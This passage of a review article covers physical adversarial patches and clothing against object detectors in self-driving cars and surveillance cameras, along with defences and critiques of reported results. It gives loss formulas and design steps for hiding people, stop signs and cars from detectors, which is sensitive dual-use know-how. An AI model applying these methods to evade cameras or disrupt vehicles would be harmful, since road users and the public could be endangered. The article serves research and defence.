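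5. It adds an object that the detector has found in H frames in a row, and drops one that has had no matching box for R frames in a row.

For a camera that takes 30 frames per second, Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation of H = 6 and R = 60. The tracker then needs 0.2 seconds to accept an object and 2 seconds to give it up. Here is what could happen with a stop sign:

| Frames | Detector | Tracker |
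|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Finds the sign | Does not yet count it as an object |
| 6 | Finds the sign | Adds the sign |
| 7–65 | Misses the sign 59 times | Keeps the sign at its predicted position |
| 66 | Finds the sign | Resets the count of misses |
| 67–126 | Misses the sign 60 times | Drops the sign at frame 126 |

The detector missed the sign in 89% of the first 66 frames, but the tracker didn't lose it. Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack would need a success rate above 98% to erase a tracked object, and no attack had come close to that. Eykholt and colleagues' poster, for example, hid a stop sign from YOLO v2 in 72.5% of outdoor frames. At that rate, if each frame were independent, the chance of missing the sign in 60 given consecutive frames would be about 4 in a billion.

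However, this requirement depends heavily on R. Baidu's Apollo driving software drops an object after 6 missed frames, and the same poster would cause six misses in a row about 15% of the time. Real misses also tend to come in runs, which helps the attacker. An attacker who hides the sign from the start does not need to cause R misses in a row, and only has to prevent the detector from finding the sign in H frames in a row.

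An attacker can also target the tracker. In Jia and colleagues' tracker hijacking attack, a patch on the back of a car makes the detector replace the car's real box with a similar one slightly to the side. The false box still overlaps the predicted position enough for the tracker to accept it, so the tracker estimates that the car is moving sideways. By the time the attack stops, the tracked object may have drifted too far to match the real car. The tracker can then keep the false track for up to R frames, and it does not add the real car again until H frames have passed.

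Jia and colleagues tested the attack on 20 driving videos that they chose as suitable from a random sample of 100. In half, they tried to make a parked car appear to move into the lane, which could cause an emergency stop. In the others, they tried to make a car ahead appear to move out of the lane, which could cause a crash. The attack needed two to three frames on average and succeeded almost every time with three, while simply erasing the car's box for three frames worked at most 25% of the time.

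With the recommended settings, the phantom car lasts up to 2 seconds, but the real one disappears for only 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle at 30 mph travels less than 3 metres. The emergency stop therefore seems the more realistic danger. Jia and colleagues tested all of this on recorded video that they altered digitally, and left printed patches for future work.

### When the car has to see the sign

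In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether attacks on stop signs make a car run them. They printed full-size signs with RP2, SIB and FTE patterns, filmed them at the roadside at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then simulated a car with a tracker, Apollo's route planner and standard speed and steering controls, and randomly deleted its stop-sign detections to match the measured rates. The simulated car made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

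The five pairings of attack and detector had an average success rate of about 45% on the detector alone, and the best reached 71.2%, but the car never crossed the stop line.

The explanation is the braking distance, which is v²/2a for a car with speed v and deceleration a. With hard braking at 6 m/s², that is about 10 metres at 25 mph, 15 metres at 30 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph. The car has to detect the sign before it gets that close. SIB reduced YOLO v3's detection rate from 80.1% to 38.2% at 20 to 25 metres, but at 15 to 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames. A car at 30 mph therefore had time to stop.

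The 71.2% figure, for RP2 against YOLO v2, is also less impressive than it looks. These are the detection rates behind it:

| Distance | Unaltered sign | RP2 sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

YOLO v2 could not detect the altered or the ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres, yet every miss of the altered sign at that range counts as a success for the attack. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The pattern reduced detection only within 10 metres, which is too close for a car at 25 mph to stop in time.

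Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for driving and called them SysAdv. Earlier attackers had used expectation over transformation (EOT) with all sign sizes equally likely, but a camera in a moving car sees mostly small signs. A sign of width L at distance D has an apparent width of s = fL/D, where f is the camera's focal length. At constant speed, the number of frames at each apparent size is proportional to 1/s², so a 30-pixel sign is four times as common as a 60-pixel one. SysAdv samples sizes in these proportions. It also leaves out distances shorter than the braking distance and those at which the detector would rarely find the sign anyway.

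The table shows how often the simulated car ran the sign. It leaves out speeds at which the car did not reliably stop even for an unaltered sign.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
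| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The 10% result also required making the pattern smoother. Averaged over the three pairs of attack and detector, success on the detector alone rose only from 55% to 74%, but in the range that matters for braking it rose from 31% to 69%. Faster cars were more vulnerable because they have to detect the sign from farther away, where the patterns work best.

For the same reason, the original attacks might have worked better against a car that brakes gently. At 3.4 m/s², a car travelling at 35 mph needs about 36 metres to stop. When Wang, Luo and colleagues simulated this with Apollo's tracker settings, the original FTE attack on YOLO v5 made the car run the sign in 20% of trials. The figure rose to 50% with the settings of Autoware, another open driving system, which drops an object after 5 missed frames. Both figures fell to zero when the car braked hard.

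In the same simulator, an existing T-shirt pattern made the car hit a pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, so the zero result does not extend to other objects either. The SysAdv version raised the rate to 82%.

The simulated car lacked the production cars' sign memory, so SysAdv might be less effective on a real car. But the simulation deleted each detection independently, which may have made the car less likely to lose the sign than it would be in reality.

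Some attacks are now optimized to change how the car drives. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) targets complete driving programs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Some of these programs predict a series of points (xᵢ, yᵢ) that the car should drive through, with the car at (0, 0). To make the car stop, the attacker designs a patch that minimizes the sum of xᵢ² + yᵢ², which pulls the points towards the car. The researchers then run the whole program in the simulator to see what the car does.

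### Patches for unknown detectors

An attacker usually doesn't know which detector a production car has. Two recent patch designs address this problem, although neither team tested a complete vehicle.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvAD, which optimizes one patch against YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN together. It adjusts the weight given to each detector during training so that neither dominates. The researchers tested the patch on both detectors and on SSD, which was not used in training.

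They measured the damage by mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct. On a standard set of everyday photographs, the results were:

| Patch | YOLO v5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 53.8 | 45.6 | 52.1 |
| AdvPatch, an older design trained on YOLO v5 | 25.2 | 33.6 | 37.5 |
| AdvAD | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |

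The white patch is a control, because any patch hides part of the object. SSD is the only fair test of transfer for AdvAD, which lowered SSD's score by 20 points more than the white patch did. But the older patch had already achieved most of that reduction, and AdvAD lowered the score by only about 5 points more. When Zhu and colleagues trained on other pairs of detectors, the detector they left out scored between 28 and 34, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of SSD.

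Zhu and colleagues also placed the patch on trucks in CARLA and ran a detector on the resulting images, but the detector did not control a vehicle. They photographed printed patches outdoors and indoors and describe the success rate as high, but give no figure.

A lower mAP doesn't necessarily mean that a car would fail to detect a pedestrian. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* that a patch can break one good box around a pedestrian into several poor ones. If none of these overlaps the correct box enough, the pedestrian counts as missed, although a car would probably still brake for a box around someone's head and shoulders.

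Their alternative, the practical attack success rate, counts a person as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps them. An image counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden. The test is strict for each person, but images of crowds pass more easily because the detector may miss somebody even without an attack. Even patches of random noise scored between 16% and 23%.

Cao and colleagues' own attack, P3A, needs only one detector for training. For each candidate box, it multiplies the objectness, the "person" score and the overlap with the largest person in the image, then lowers the highest product. Since pedestrians look small in high-resolution driving footage, the researchers also added wide borders to half of the training images to make the people in them relatively smaller.

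The tests of P3A covered 11 detectors and nine sets of images, seven of them from driving. A patch trained on YOLO v2 had a success rate of 47.5% against Faster R-CNN, compared with 26.0% for T-SEA, the method P3A builds on, and 23.1% for random noise. Against YOLO v4, its success rate was only 31.2%, compared with 18.2% for noise. By this measure, T-SEA barely transferred to Faster R-CNN, and any patch would have produced a good part of P3A's success there.

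In a physical test, Cao and colleagues fixed a patch printed on A4 paper to a pedestrian's chest and drove towards them from 20 metres away at about 7 km/h, filming with a phone inside the car. YOLO v4-tiny, a small object detector, missed the person for 69 frames in a row, or 2.3 seconds. The best of three older patches hid the person for 12 frames. The researchers ran the detector on the phone's video, so the test did not involve the car's own driving system.

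The 69 misses came in the last 4 metres before the car reached the pedestrian. At 30 mph, a car needs about 15 metres to stop even with hard braking, so a detector that detects the person until the car is 4 metres away has given its warning in time. At 7 km/h, the stopping distance is about 30 centimetres, and the outcome would depend on the tracker. A tracker that drops an object after 6 missed frames would lose the pedestrian almost at once, while one that allows 60 missed frames would keep tracking them until the car was about half a metre away.

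## Printed patterns that hide people and vehicles from cameras

Printed patterns can also stop surveillance systems from detecting people. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) designed a patch that hides a person from YOLO v2. The patch is about 40 centimetres square, and the person holds it in front of their body on a piece of cardboard. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had tried this kind of attack on anything as varied as people.

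Stop signs are easier targets than people because they all have the same shape, usually have the same colours, and nearly always stand at the side of a road. The attacker also knows where on the sign the pattern will go. People differ in clothes, skin colour, size and pose, appear in many kinds of places, and can turn their backs to the camera. A person's body also has no fixed spot for the patch.

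Thys and colleagues therefore optimized the patch on photographs of many different people. They ran YOLO v2 on Inria, a standard collection of pedestrian photographs, and used its boxes to locate the people. Their program pasted the current patch at a fixed position in each box, with random changes in rotation, size, noise, brightness and contrast, as in expectation over transformation (EOT). It then ran the detector again and changed the patch's pixels to reduce this loss:

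L = α · L_nps + β · L_tv + L_obj

Minimizing L_obj, the highest objectness score in the image, hides the target from the detector. L_obj works like the highest stop-sign probability in Eykholt and colleagues' disappearance attack. The other two terms resemble penalties in that attack and help keep the patch effective after it is printed and filmed. The researchers chose the weights of these two terms, α and β, by experiment.

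L_nps, the non-printability score, keeps the patch close to colours that a printer can produce:

L_nps = Σ min |p − c|, summed over every pixel p, with c the nearest printable colour

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a printer can produce only 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A pixel at 0.6 then adds 0.1 to the score, and a pixel at 0.5 adds nothing.

L_tv, the total variation, compares each pixel with its neighbours below and to the right:

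L_tv = Σ √((p(i, j) − p(i+1, j))² + (p(i, j) − p(i, j+1))²)

A pixel that differs from both neighbours by 0.3 adds 0.42 to the penalty, while one that differs by 0.03 adds 0.04. This pushes the patch towards smooth areas of colour.

Thys and colleagues also tried two other versions of L_obj, one that lowered the probability of the class "person" and one that lowered the product of that probability and the objectness. They pasted the finished patches into test photographs and counted how many people YOLO v2 still found:

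| Patch | People detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Lowers the "person" probability | 77.6% |
| Lowers the product of both | 39.3% |
| Lowers objectness | 26.5% |

The first figure is 100% by definition, because the researchers used the detector's own boxes on the unaltered photographs as the correct answers. The random patch shows that covering part of the body with any pattern hides about 13% of people.

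Lowering only the "person" probability did little better than noise. It tended to turn the person into some other class, and a patch optimized on the product of that probability and objectness came to look like a teddy bear, one of YOLO v2's classes. Such a patch is less likely to work on a detector not trained on teddy bears. Objectness isn't tied to any class, and lowering it removes the box.

The researchers also filmed people holding a printed copy of the patch. They report that it generally worked well, but do not say how often. The patch had to be in the middle of the body, because the optimization had only placed it there. It also transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

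### Patterns for clothes

A patch on someone's chest does nothing when the camera is behind them. From the side, the camera sees only part of the patch. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) call this the segment-missing problem in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*. Covering a garment with copies of the patch doesn't fully solve it, because the camera may still see only pieces of several copies.

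Hu and colleagues measured this with average precision (AP), the single-class version of mAP. Thys and colleagues' patch lowered YOLO v2's AP to 35.2 when the whole patch was visible, but the AP was 82.7 when Hu and colleagues tiled the patch across a sheet and used random pieces of the sheet.

Their alternative, AdvTexture, is a pattern in which any large enough piece should work. First, they train a generator, a network that turns random numbers into patterns. It applies the same operations at every position, so if small pieces of its output fool the detector, pieces from anywhere on a much larger sheet should too. This stage alone brought the AP down to 47.0. Second, they search for the most effective input numbers, arranged in a small square whose opposite edges join up. Repeating the square gives a continuous pattern of any size. Random pieces of this pattern lowered the AP to 36.2,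 almost as low as the older patch did when fully visible.

Cloth also folds, and Hu and colleagues simulated this with thin plate splines, a method that moves a few points on a surface and smoothly bends the rest to follow. Xu and colleagues had earlier used the same method for the printed patch on their adversarial T-shirt.

A tailor made a T-shirt, a skirt and a dress from printed polyester. Three people turned slowly in front of a camera 2 metres away, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames for each garment. Against YOLO v2, the success rate was 89% for the dress, 77% for the T-shirt and 29% for the skirt, compared with 9% for cloth in random colours. Larger garments worked better because more of the pattern was visible. The attack was weakest from the side, where less of the pattern was visible, and it also weakened as the person moved further away.

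These success rates are averages over nine confidence thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, which makes them hard to apply to a real system. If a detector finds someone in every frame with a confidence of 0.55, that person counts as hidden at the four thresholds from 0.6 upwards, so the attack's success rate is 44%. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would still detect them in every frame.

The test also counted a person as detected only if a box overlapped the correct one with an IoU above 0.5. Hu was the lead author of a later paper that criticized this rule, as Cao and colleagues also did. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, point out that a detector may draw a box that is much too large but still shows that it has found the person. They dressed a computer model of a person in several patterns, including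 their new one, AdvCaT, and measured the success rate against Faster R-CNN with different limits:

| Pattern | IoU limit 0.5 | IoU limit 0.3 | IoU limit 0.1 | IoU limit 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' patch, tiled | 86.0% | 75.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| AdvTexture | 100.0% | 87.1% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| AdvCaT | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 95.2% |

AdvTexture looks perfect at the usual limit but almost useless at the lowest one. In most of these images, it made the detector draw a badly fitting box, which would still alert a guard. Some of the successes in the earlier physical tests were probably also badly fitting boxes, although the detector and the images were different.

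AdvCaT also tries to look like ordinary clothing. It imitates camouflage, which consists of irregular patches in a few fixed colours. The design scatters control points over the cloth, several for each colour, and the colour of a spot depends on which points are near it. For a pixel at position x, the probability of colour k is:

p_k(x) = w_k(x) / Σᵢ wᵢ(x), where wᵢ(x) = Σⱼ exp(−‖x − bᵢⱼ‖ / α)

Here bᵢⱼ is the position of control point j for colour i, and α sets how sharply the colours separate. If α = 10 and a pixel is 10 pixels from a green point and 30 from a brown one, it is green with a probability of 0.88. Another mathematical trick then picks a colour while still letting gradients through, so the optimization can move the control points until the camouflage fools the detector.

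To simulate folds and movement, Hu and colleagues bent a three-dimensional model of the clothes. A printer needs the pattern as flat pieces, but stretching those pieces directly caused errors, such as colours from the back of the shirt appearing on a sleeve. They therefore made a second flat map that keeps points together if they touch on the finished shirt. The program distorts the pattern on this map and then looks up each colour on the printable pieces.

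This simulation raised the success rate of the printed and sewn clothes against Faster R-CNN from 19% to 86%. Random camouflage never hid anyone. The tests counted people as detected at an IoU of only 0.1. All three actors were between 175 and 178 centimetres tall, so the tests provide little evidence about other body shapes.

The researchers also asked 93 people to rate how natural T-shirts looked in pictures, from 1 (not at all) to 7. AdvCaT scored 4.89, compared with 5.05 and 6.08 for two ordinary patterns. It worked much better on some detectors than on others. In digital tests, a pattern made for Faster R-CNN succeeded 92% of the time against the closely related Mask R-CNN, 65% against the transformer-based Deformable DETR, and 23% against YOLO v3.

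All of these clothes were tested on detectors published in 2021 or earlier, so the results don't show how well the clothes would work against the software in a current camera.

### A patch tested on newer detectors

In April 2026, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, presented TriPatch, which they tested on detectors up to YOLO v9. They argue that lowering a single score leaves the rest of the detector free to compensate, so TriPatch targets three things at once:

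L = λ₁ · L_det + λ₂ · L_iou + λ₃ · L_nms + λ₄ · L_app

L_det is the average confidence of the boxes labelled "person". L_iou multiplies each box's confidence by its overlap with the real person, which penalizes boxes that are both confident and accurate. L_app keeps the patch at medium brightness, with smooth colour changes but enough contrast to work.

L_nms is meant to disrupt non-maximum suppression (NMS), the filter that removes duplicate boxes. For every pair of high-scoring boxes, it averages:

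log(1 + exp(IoU(Bᵢ, Bⱼ) − τ)) · cᵢ · cⱼ

where cᵢ and cⱼ are the two confidences and τ is the overlap above which NMS deletes a box. Yan and colleagues say this makes the boxes spread out or suppress each other. However, the formula penalizes overlap, so it can only encourage them to spread out, and boxes that are further apart are more likely to survive NMS. Even when boxes do suppress each other, NMS keeps the best one.

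The term probably helps mainly by lowering confidence. Two boxes with confidences of 0.9, an overlap of 0.8 and τ = 0.5 give a value of 0.69. Moving the boxes apart until the overlap is 0.2 reduces the value to 0.45, but lowering both confidences to 0.5 instead reduces it to 0.21. Yan and colleagues do report that the attack got weaker when they removed any of the three main terms.

On the Inria photographs, each patch was first tested on the detector it was made for. The table compares mAP under TriPatch with mAP under Thys and colleagues' 2019 method, and lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

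| Detector | 2019 method | TriPatch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| YOLO v3 | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| YOLO v4 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| YOLO v8 | 16.2 | 7.4 |
| YOLO v9 | 15.8 | 7.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.4 | 28.4 |

Seven years of research barely improved attacks on YOLO v3 and v4. Newer detectors were no safer from the old method than those two. The tests did not include a random patch as a control, so it is unclear how much of the drop in detection comes from covering part of the body.

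Yan and colleagues describe an attacker who sees only the detector's output. That would make transfer to other detectors the most important test, but the results are hard to interpret because the table headings and the text differ on which detector was the target. The text is more plausible, since the headings would mean that a patch made for YOLO v2 harmed YOLO v4 more than YOLO v2. If the text is right, patches made for YOLO versions lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP to between 32 and 44, compared with 28 for a patch made for Faster R-CNN.

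For the physical test, volunteers wore a printed patch 24 centimetres square. The researchers placed the camera 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres away, directly in front of the person or 30 degrees to either side, and made 20 attempts at each of the nine positions. They describe the success rates as high, with the best results from the front and at 1 to 1.5 metres.

The paper calls 1.5 metres far-range for surveillance, but many cameras are much further from the people they film. From 9 metres, the same patch would look only a sixth as wide. The tests therefore show that the patch can hide someone close to a camera, but provide little evidence about whether it would hide someone crossing a car park.

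### Defences that remove the patch

Many defences try to find a patch and erase it before the detector processes the image. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences under the same conditions, using 94 types of patches and 94,000 images. Four of the defences work as follows:

- LGS smooths any area where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, on the assumption that patches are more jagged than ordinary images.
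- NAPGuard is an object detector trained to find patches.
- PAD divides the image into regions and removes those that don't seem to belong with the rest.
- NutNet uses a generative model, trained to reproduce ordinary images, to find areas that don't look like them.

Without a defence, the attacks reduced the detectors' average precision for people to a mean of 31. The defences NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard all raised it to about 76, and LGS raised it to 72. PAD took around 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video.

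The researchers then printed 30 of the patches and photographed them with a phone, taking 540 frames at 3, 6 and 9 metres, at angles from −90 to 90 degrees and under five light levels. The patches became less effective with distance, with AP rising from about 60 to 85 as the camera moved back to 9 metres. The defences did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera, where AP was 30 to 50 points lower than at other angles. More light weakened the attacks and helped the defences. With only 18 frames per patch spread over all these conditions, the overall trends are more reliable than the result for any single combination.

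LGS and NAPGuard removed the printed patches effectively. PAD, which had been among the best in the digital tests, did worse than many of the others. It found the patches, but it often mistook the people for patches too and erased them, so the detector missed them. PAD relies on differences in meaning between parts of an image, and a person in front of a wall is probably as different from the wall as a patch is from a shirt. In the digital tests, PAD had also tended to mark large areas of background as part of the patch.

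A defence can be useful without finding the whole patch. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet, which was only average at this, was the best at stopping attacks. Erasing part of a patch may be enough to disable it, and a defence that erases too much can remove the person from the image. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend judging a defence by whether the detector finds people again.

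They also found that the defences did little against natural-looking patches, such as patterns resembling a dog. NAPGuard raised AP by 8 points against one such patch, compared with 43 points against the more conspicuous T-SEA. But the natural-looking patches were weak to begin with. Detectors without a defence still had an AP of 73 against that patch and only 37 against T-SEA. With NAPGuard, the scores were 81 and 79, so the natural-looking patch hid people no better than T-SEA did.

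The choice of training examples mattered more. With SAC, a defence that outlines patches pixel by pixel, detectors had an average precision of only 4 against a pattern called AdvCloak. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their own collection of patches, which did not include AdvCloak, average precision rose to 71. A defence trained on a narrow set of patches can therefore fail almost completely on a new one, and more varied training helps.

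Attackers can also design a patch to get past a known defence, which researchers call an adaptive attack. For example, LGS detects jagged areas, so an attacker can add a term to the loss that makes the patch smoother. Zheng and colleagues' adaptive attacks easily got past SAC, but PAD remained fairly robust because its complexity makes useful gradients hard to compute. Attackers may be able to get around this with a method that doesn't need gradients.

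Patterned clothes are harder for these defences because there is no small area to erase. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one outfit defeated several defences in tests that included both digital images and real clothes.

### Training the detector on attacks

Adversarial training changes the detector itself, so it doesn't depend on finding the patch. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, developed a version meant to work against both patches and clothes. Like other adversarial training, it looks for weights θ that keep the loss small even under a strong attack:

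minimize E[max L(θ, x + δ, y)] over θ, with the maximum taken over δ

In PBCAT, δ combines strong changes to small areas with very weak changes to the whole image. During training, the method goes through these steps:

1. For about half of the objects in an image, it picks a random square near the middle of the object's box. For a person in a box of 100 by 200 pixels, the square is 63 pixels wide and covers about 20% of the box.
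2. It divides the square into 64 smaller ones and keeps the 32 where the loss is most sensitive to changes. In the example, these cover about 10% of the box.
3. It changes the pixels in those 32 squares by up to 64 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, in the direction that increases the loss.
4. It also changes every pixel in the image by up to 4 steps, which is barely visible.
5. It updates the detector to find the objects anyway.

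The square's position has to be random because a detector could otherwise learn to use the patch to predict where the box should go. To save time, PBCAT calculates the changes to the image and to the weights in the same backward pass. Training Faster R-CNN this way took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for an existing method that uses only the weak changes.

Training with small square patches alone did almost nothing. Faster R-CNN's AP was 35.4 against Thys and colleagues' patch, slightly worse than an ordinary detector's 37.3, and below 2 against both kinds of clothing. Larger patches didn't help much either, and the largest made the results worse. Li and colleagues suspect that a very large patch destroys too much information about the object for the detector to learn from. The weak changes cover the whole image without destroying too much information. Adding them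 raised AP to 24.9 against AdvTexture, and choosing the most sensitive squares raised it to about 60.

Li and colleagues then compared PBCAT with other defences, using adaptive attacks that took each defence into account. These are the AP results for Faster R-CNN, with the patch tested on the Inria photographs and the clothes in simulated scenes:

| Defence | Thys and colleagues' patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT | No attack, Inria photographs | No attack, simulated scenes |
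|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 96.2 | 86.4 |
| LGS | 24.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 95.9 | 86.4 |
| NAPGuard | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 96.1 | 81.1 |
| Jedi, the best patch remover | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 92.3 | 88.1 |
| Training on weak changes only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 | 95.9 | 92.5 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 | 95.4 | 92.5 |

LGS and NAPGuard had been good at removing printed patches from Zheng and colleagues' photographs, but those patches were not designed to evade them. Here, using LGS against the patch was worse than using no defence, and NAPGuard gave almost no protection against the clothes.

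Detectors trained with PBCAT lose little accuracy when there is no attack. AP fell by 0.8 points on the Inria photographs, and Li and colleagues acknowledge a slight loss in general. On the simulated scenes it rose by 6.1 points, so the effect depends on the images. Adversarial training often reduces the accuracy of image classifiers much more. However, PBCAT's protection is incomplete, since AdvTexture still reduced the detector's AP by about a third.

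The benefit also varied between detectors. PBCAT raised the AP of DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, to 56.8 against AdvCaT but only to 16.8 against AdvTexture. Li and colleagues didn't test any YOLO models, which Jocher and colleagues describe as the most widely deployed detectors in industry, because PBCAT starts from an adversarially trained network and none was available for YOLO.

Most of these tests were digital. Li and colleagues consider that enough, since printing and changing light usually weaken an attack. They also ran the detector on four videos of people in AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes, and it detected the people in most frames. But the clothes were designed years before PBCAT, so the videos don't show how well the detector would find people in clothes made to defeat it.

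### A patterned car and a patterned shirt

In August 2026, the cybersecurity specialist Bill Swearingen took an adversarial pattern to Def Con, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. He and Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars, had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with it and driven the car past a camera made by Flock, whose cameras read number plates for police. The pattern is meant to stop the software from recognizing that there is a car, though the car still appears in the recording. Swearingen told TechCrunch that the test had proved the pattern was effective, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). Donut Media planned to release the video in the following weeks.

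Swearingen developed the patterns at home in Kansas City over about a year. His system creates a pattern, runs detection software on it and adjusts the pattern if the software still recognizes the object. This needs only the software's output, unlike the gradient methods behind AdvTexture and AdvCaT. He says he has run about 31 million tests. That averages roughly one per second for a year, so nearly all of them must have been on digital images.

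He also says the patterns defeated all 11 open-source detection models he tried, but it isn't clear from this whether one pattern defeated all 11 or each model needed its own. A pattern that works on 11 different models is more likely to work on a twelfth. Hu and colleagues suggested optimizing against several detectors at once for the same reason.

TechSpot reports that the 11 models include software used in systems associated with Flock, Axon body cameras and the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) concludes that the patterns can fool those companies' products. That doesn't follow, since a company may retrain an open-source model on its own images or add checks. Published stop-sign attacks also worked well on open-source detectors but mostly failed on production cars.

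The drive past the Flock camera is better evidence because it involved a real product. But the claim that it worked is Swearingen's own, and he has a commercial interest in it. He runs a cybersecurity company, and his Kickstarter campaign shows a T-shirt with the patterns. Donut Media also benefits if the video is popular. Jalopnik notes that Swearingen has published few technical details.

An independent check would need many passes by the same car, with and without the pattern. One drive would prove little, because the camera may fail for other reasons. Jalopnik cites a report from Roseville, California, that its Flock cameras read number plates correctly only 29% of the time. Misreading a plate isn't the same as missing a car, but at that rate an ordinary car would have its plate misread on three passes in a row about 36% of the time.

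Simon Weckert, a digital artist in Berlin, designed a patterned Hawaiian shirt called Digital Camouflage. PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You're Not Human* reports that he used an AI system to try out designs until one worked, then tested the shirt himself on the YOLO object detector. Weckert says that strong changes of colour dominate the network's early layers, while overlapping shapes break up the outline of the body. He may be right, but the test he describes couldn't confirm this, because the shirt could fool the detector for some other reason.

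PetaPixel doesn't say which version of YOLO he used or how often it missed the wearer. Any success rate would also need to be compared with the rate for an ordinary Hawaiian shirt, since even a patch of random noise hid 13% of people from YOLO v2 in 2019.

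## Patches that exploit how a detector proposes and filters boxes

The attacks described so far require the attacker to put the pattern on the object they want to hide. But a detector builds its answer from thousands of candidate boxes, and an attacker can interfere with how it proposes and filters them. This can hide objects that the pattern doesn't touch, fill the image with false objects, or slow the system down. These attacks don't apply to a classifier that gives each picture a single label, because it has no candidate boxes.

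### Hiding objects from elsewhere in the image

In 2017, Google researchers made a printed patch that caused image classifiers to report a toaster whenever the patch was in view. In *DPatch* (2018), Liu, Yang and colleagues pasted this patch into a photograph and found that Faster R-CNN still recognized everything else. They attributed the failure to the number of targets the patch would have to attack, since Faster R-CNN classifies about 20,000 regions per image.

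Their own patch, DPatch, is a square of 20 to 80 pixels a side, usually in the top left corner. They optimized it as if the patch were the only object in the image:

minimize E[L(A(x, s, P); y′, B)] over P

Here A(x, s, P) is image x with patch P pasted at position s, B is the patch's box, and y′ is the class the attacker wants the detector to report there. If the attack works, the detector concentrates its proposals on the patch and misses the real objects. Liu and colleagues counted where the proposals fell and found that most had moved to the patch.

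A 20-by-20-pixel patch designed to be detected as a television lowered Faster R-CNN's mean average precision (mAP) from 75.1 to 1.0. A "bike" patch lowered it only to 25, and placing that patch at random barely changed the result. For YOLO, the paper reports an mAP of 0 under the untargeted attack, but the scores it lists for the 20 classes average 3.4. Patches trained on one detector also worked against the other.

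All of these tests were digital, and nobody could have printed the patches. Lee and Kolter (2019) point out in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* that the DPatch program never restricted colours to the valid range from 0 to 1. A pixel with a brightness of 5 can influence a network far more than a white one, but no printer or camera can reproduce it.

Lee and Kolter reset every colour to the valid range after each step, and they changed the loss:

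maximize E[J(h(A(δ, x, t)), y)] over δ, with every pixel value of δ between 0 and 1

In this formula, h is the detector, δ is the patch, t is a random change in the patch's position, size, angle or brightness, and y lists the real objects with their boxes. The researchers suspect that DPatch's loss was too easy to satisfy, because a detector can find the patch and still find everything else without raising the loss much. The new loss counts every real object, so the attack does best when the detector misses them all.

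The table gives YOLO v3's mAP at two confidence thresholds, with both kinds of patch restricted to valid colours.

| Patch | Threshold 0.001 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 40.9 |
| DPatch | 39.6 | 26.8 |
| Lee and Kolter's patch | 13.8 | 7.2 |

Lee and Kolter summarize this as a drop from 55.4 to single digits. Those figures come from different thresholds, but the drop is large at either one. However, the patch covered up to 8% of the image and was placed at random, so it sometimes covered an object. The restricted DPatch was only slightly more effective than a random image in its place, so much of its effect may have come from covering objects.

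A patch can affect objects it doesn't touch because a detector calculates each box's score from an area much larger than the box, and a patch anywhere in that area can change the score. Using this context normally helps the detector, since a blurred shape on a road is more likely to be a car than the same shape on a table. Lu and colleagues had counted YOLO's use of surrounding pixels among the reasons that altered stop signs failed as attacks, but here it helps the attacker.

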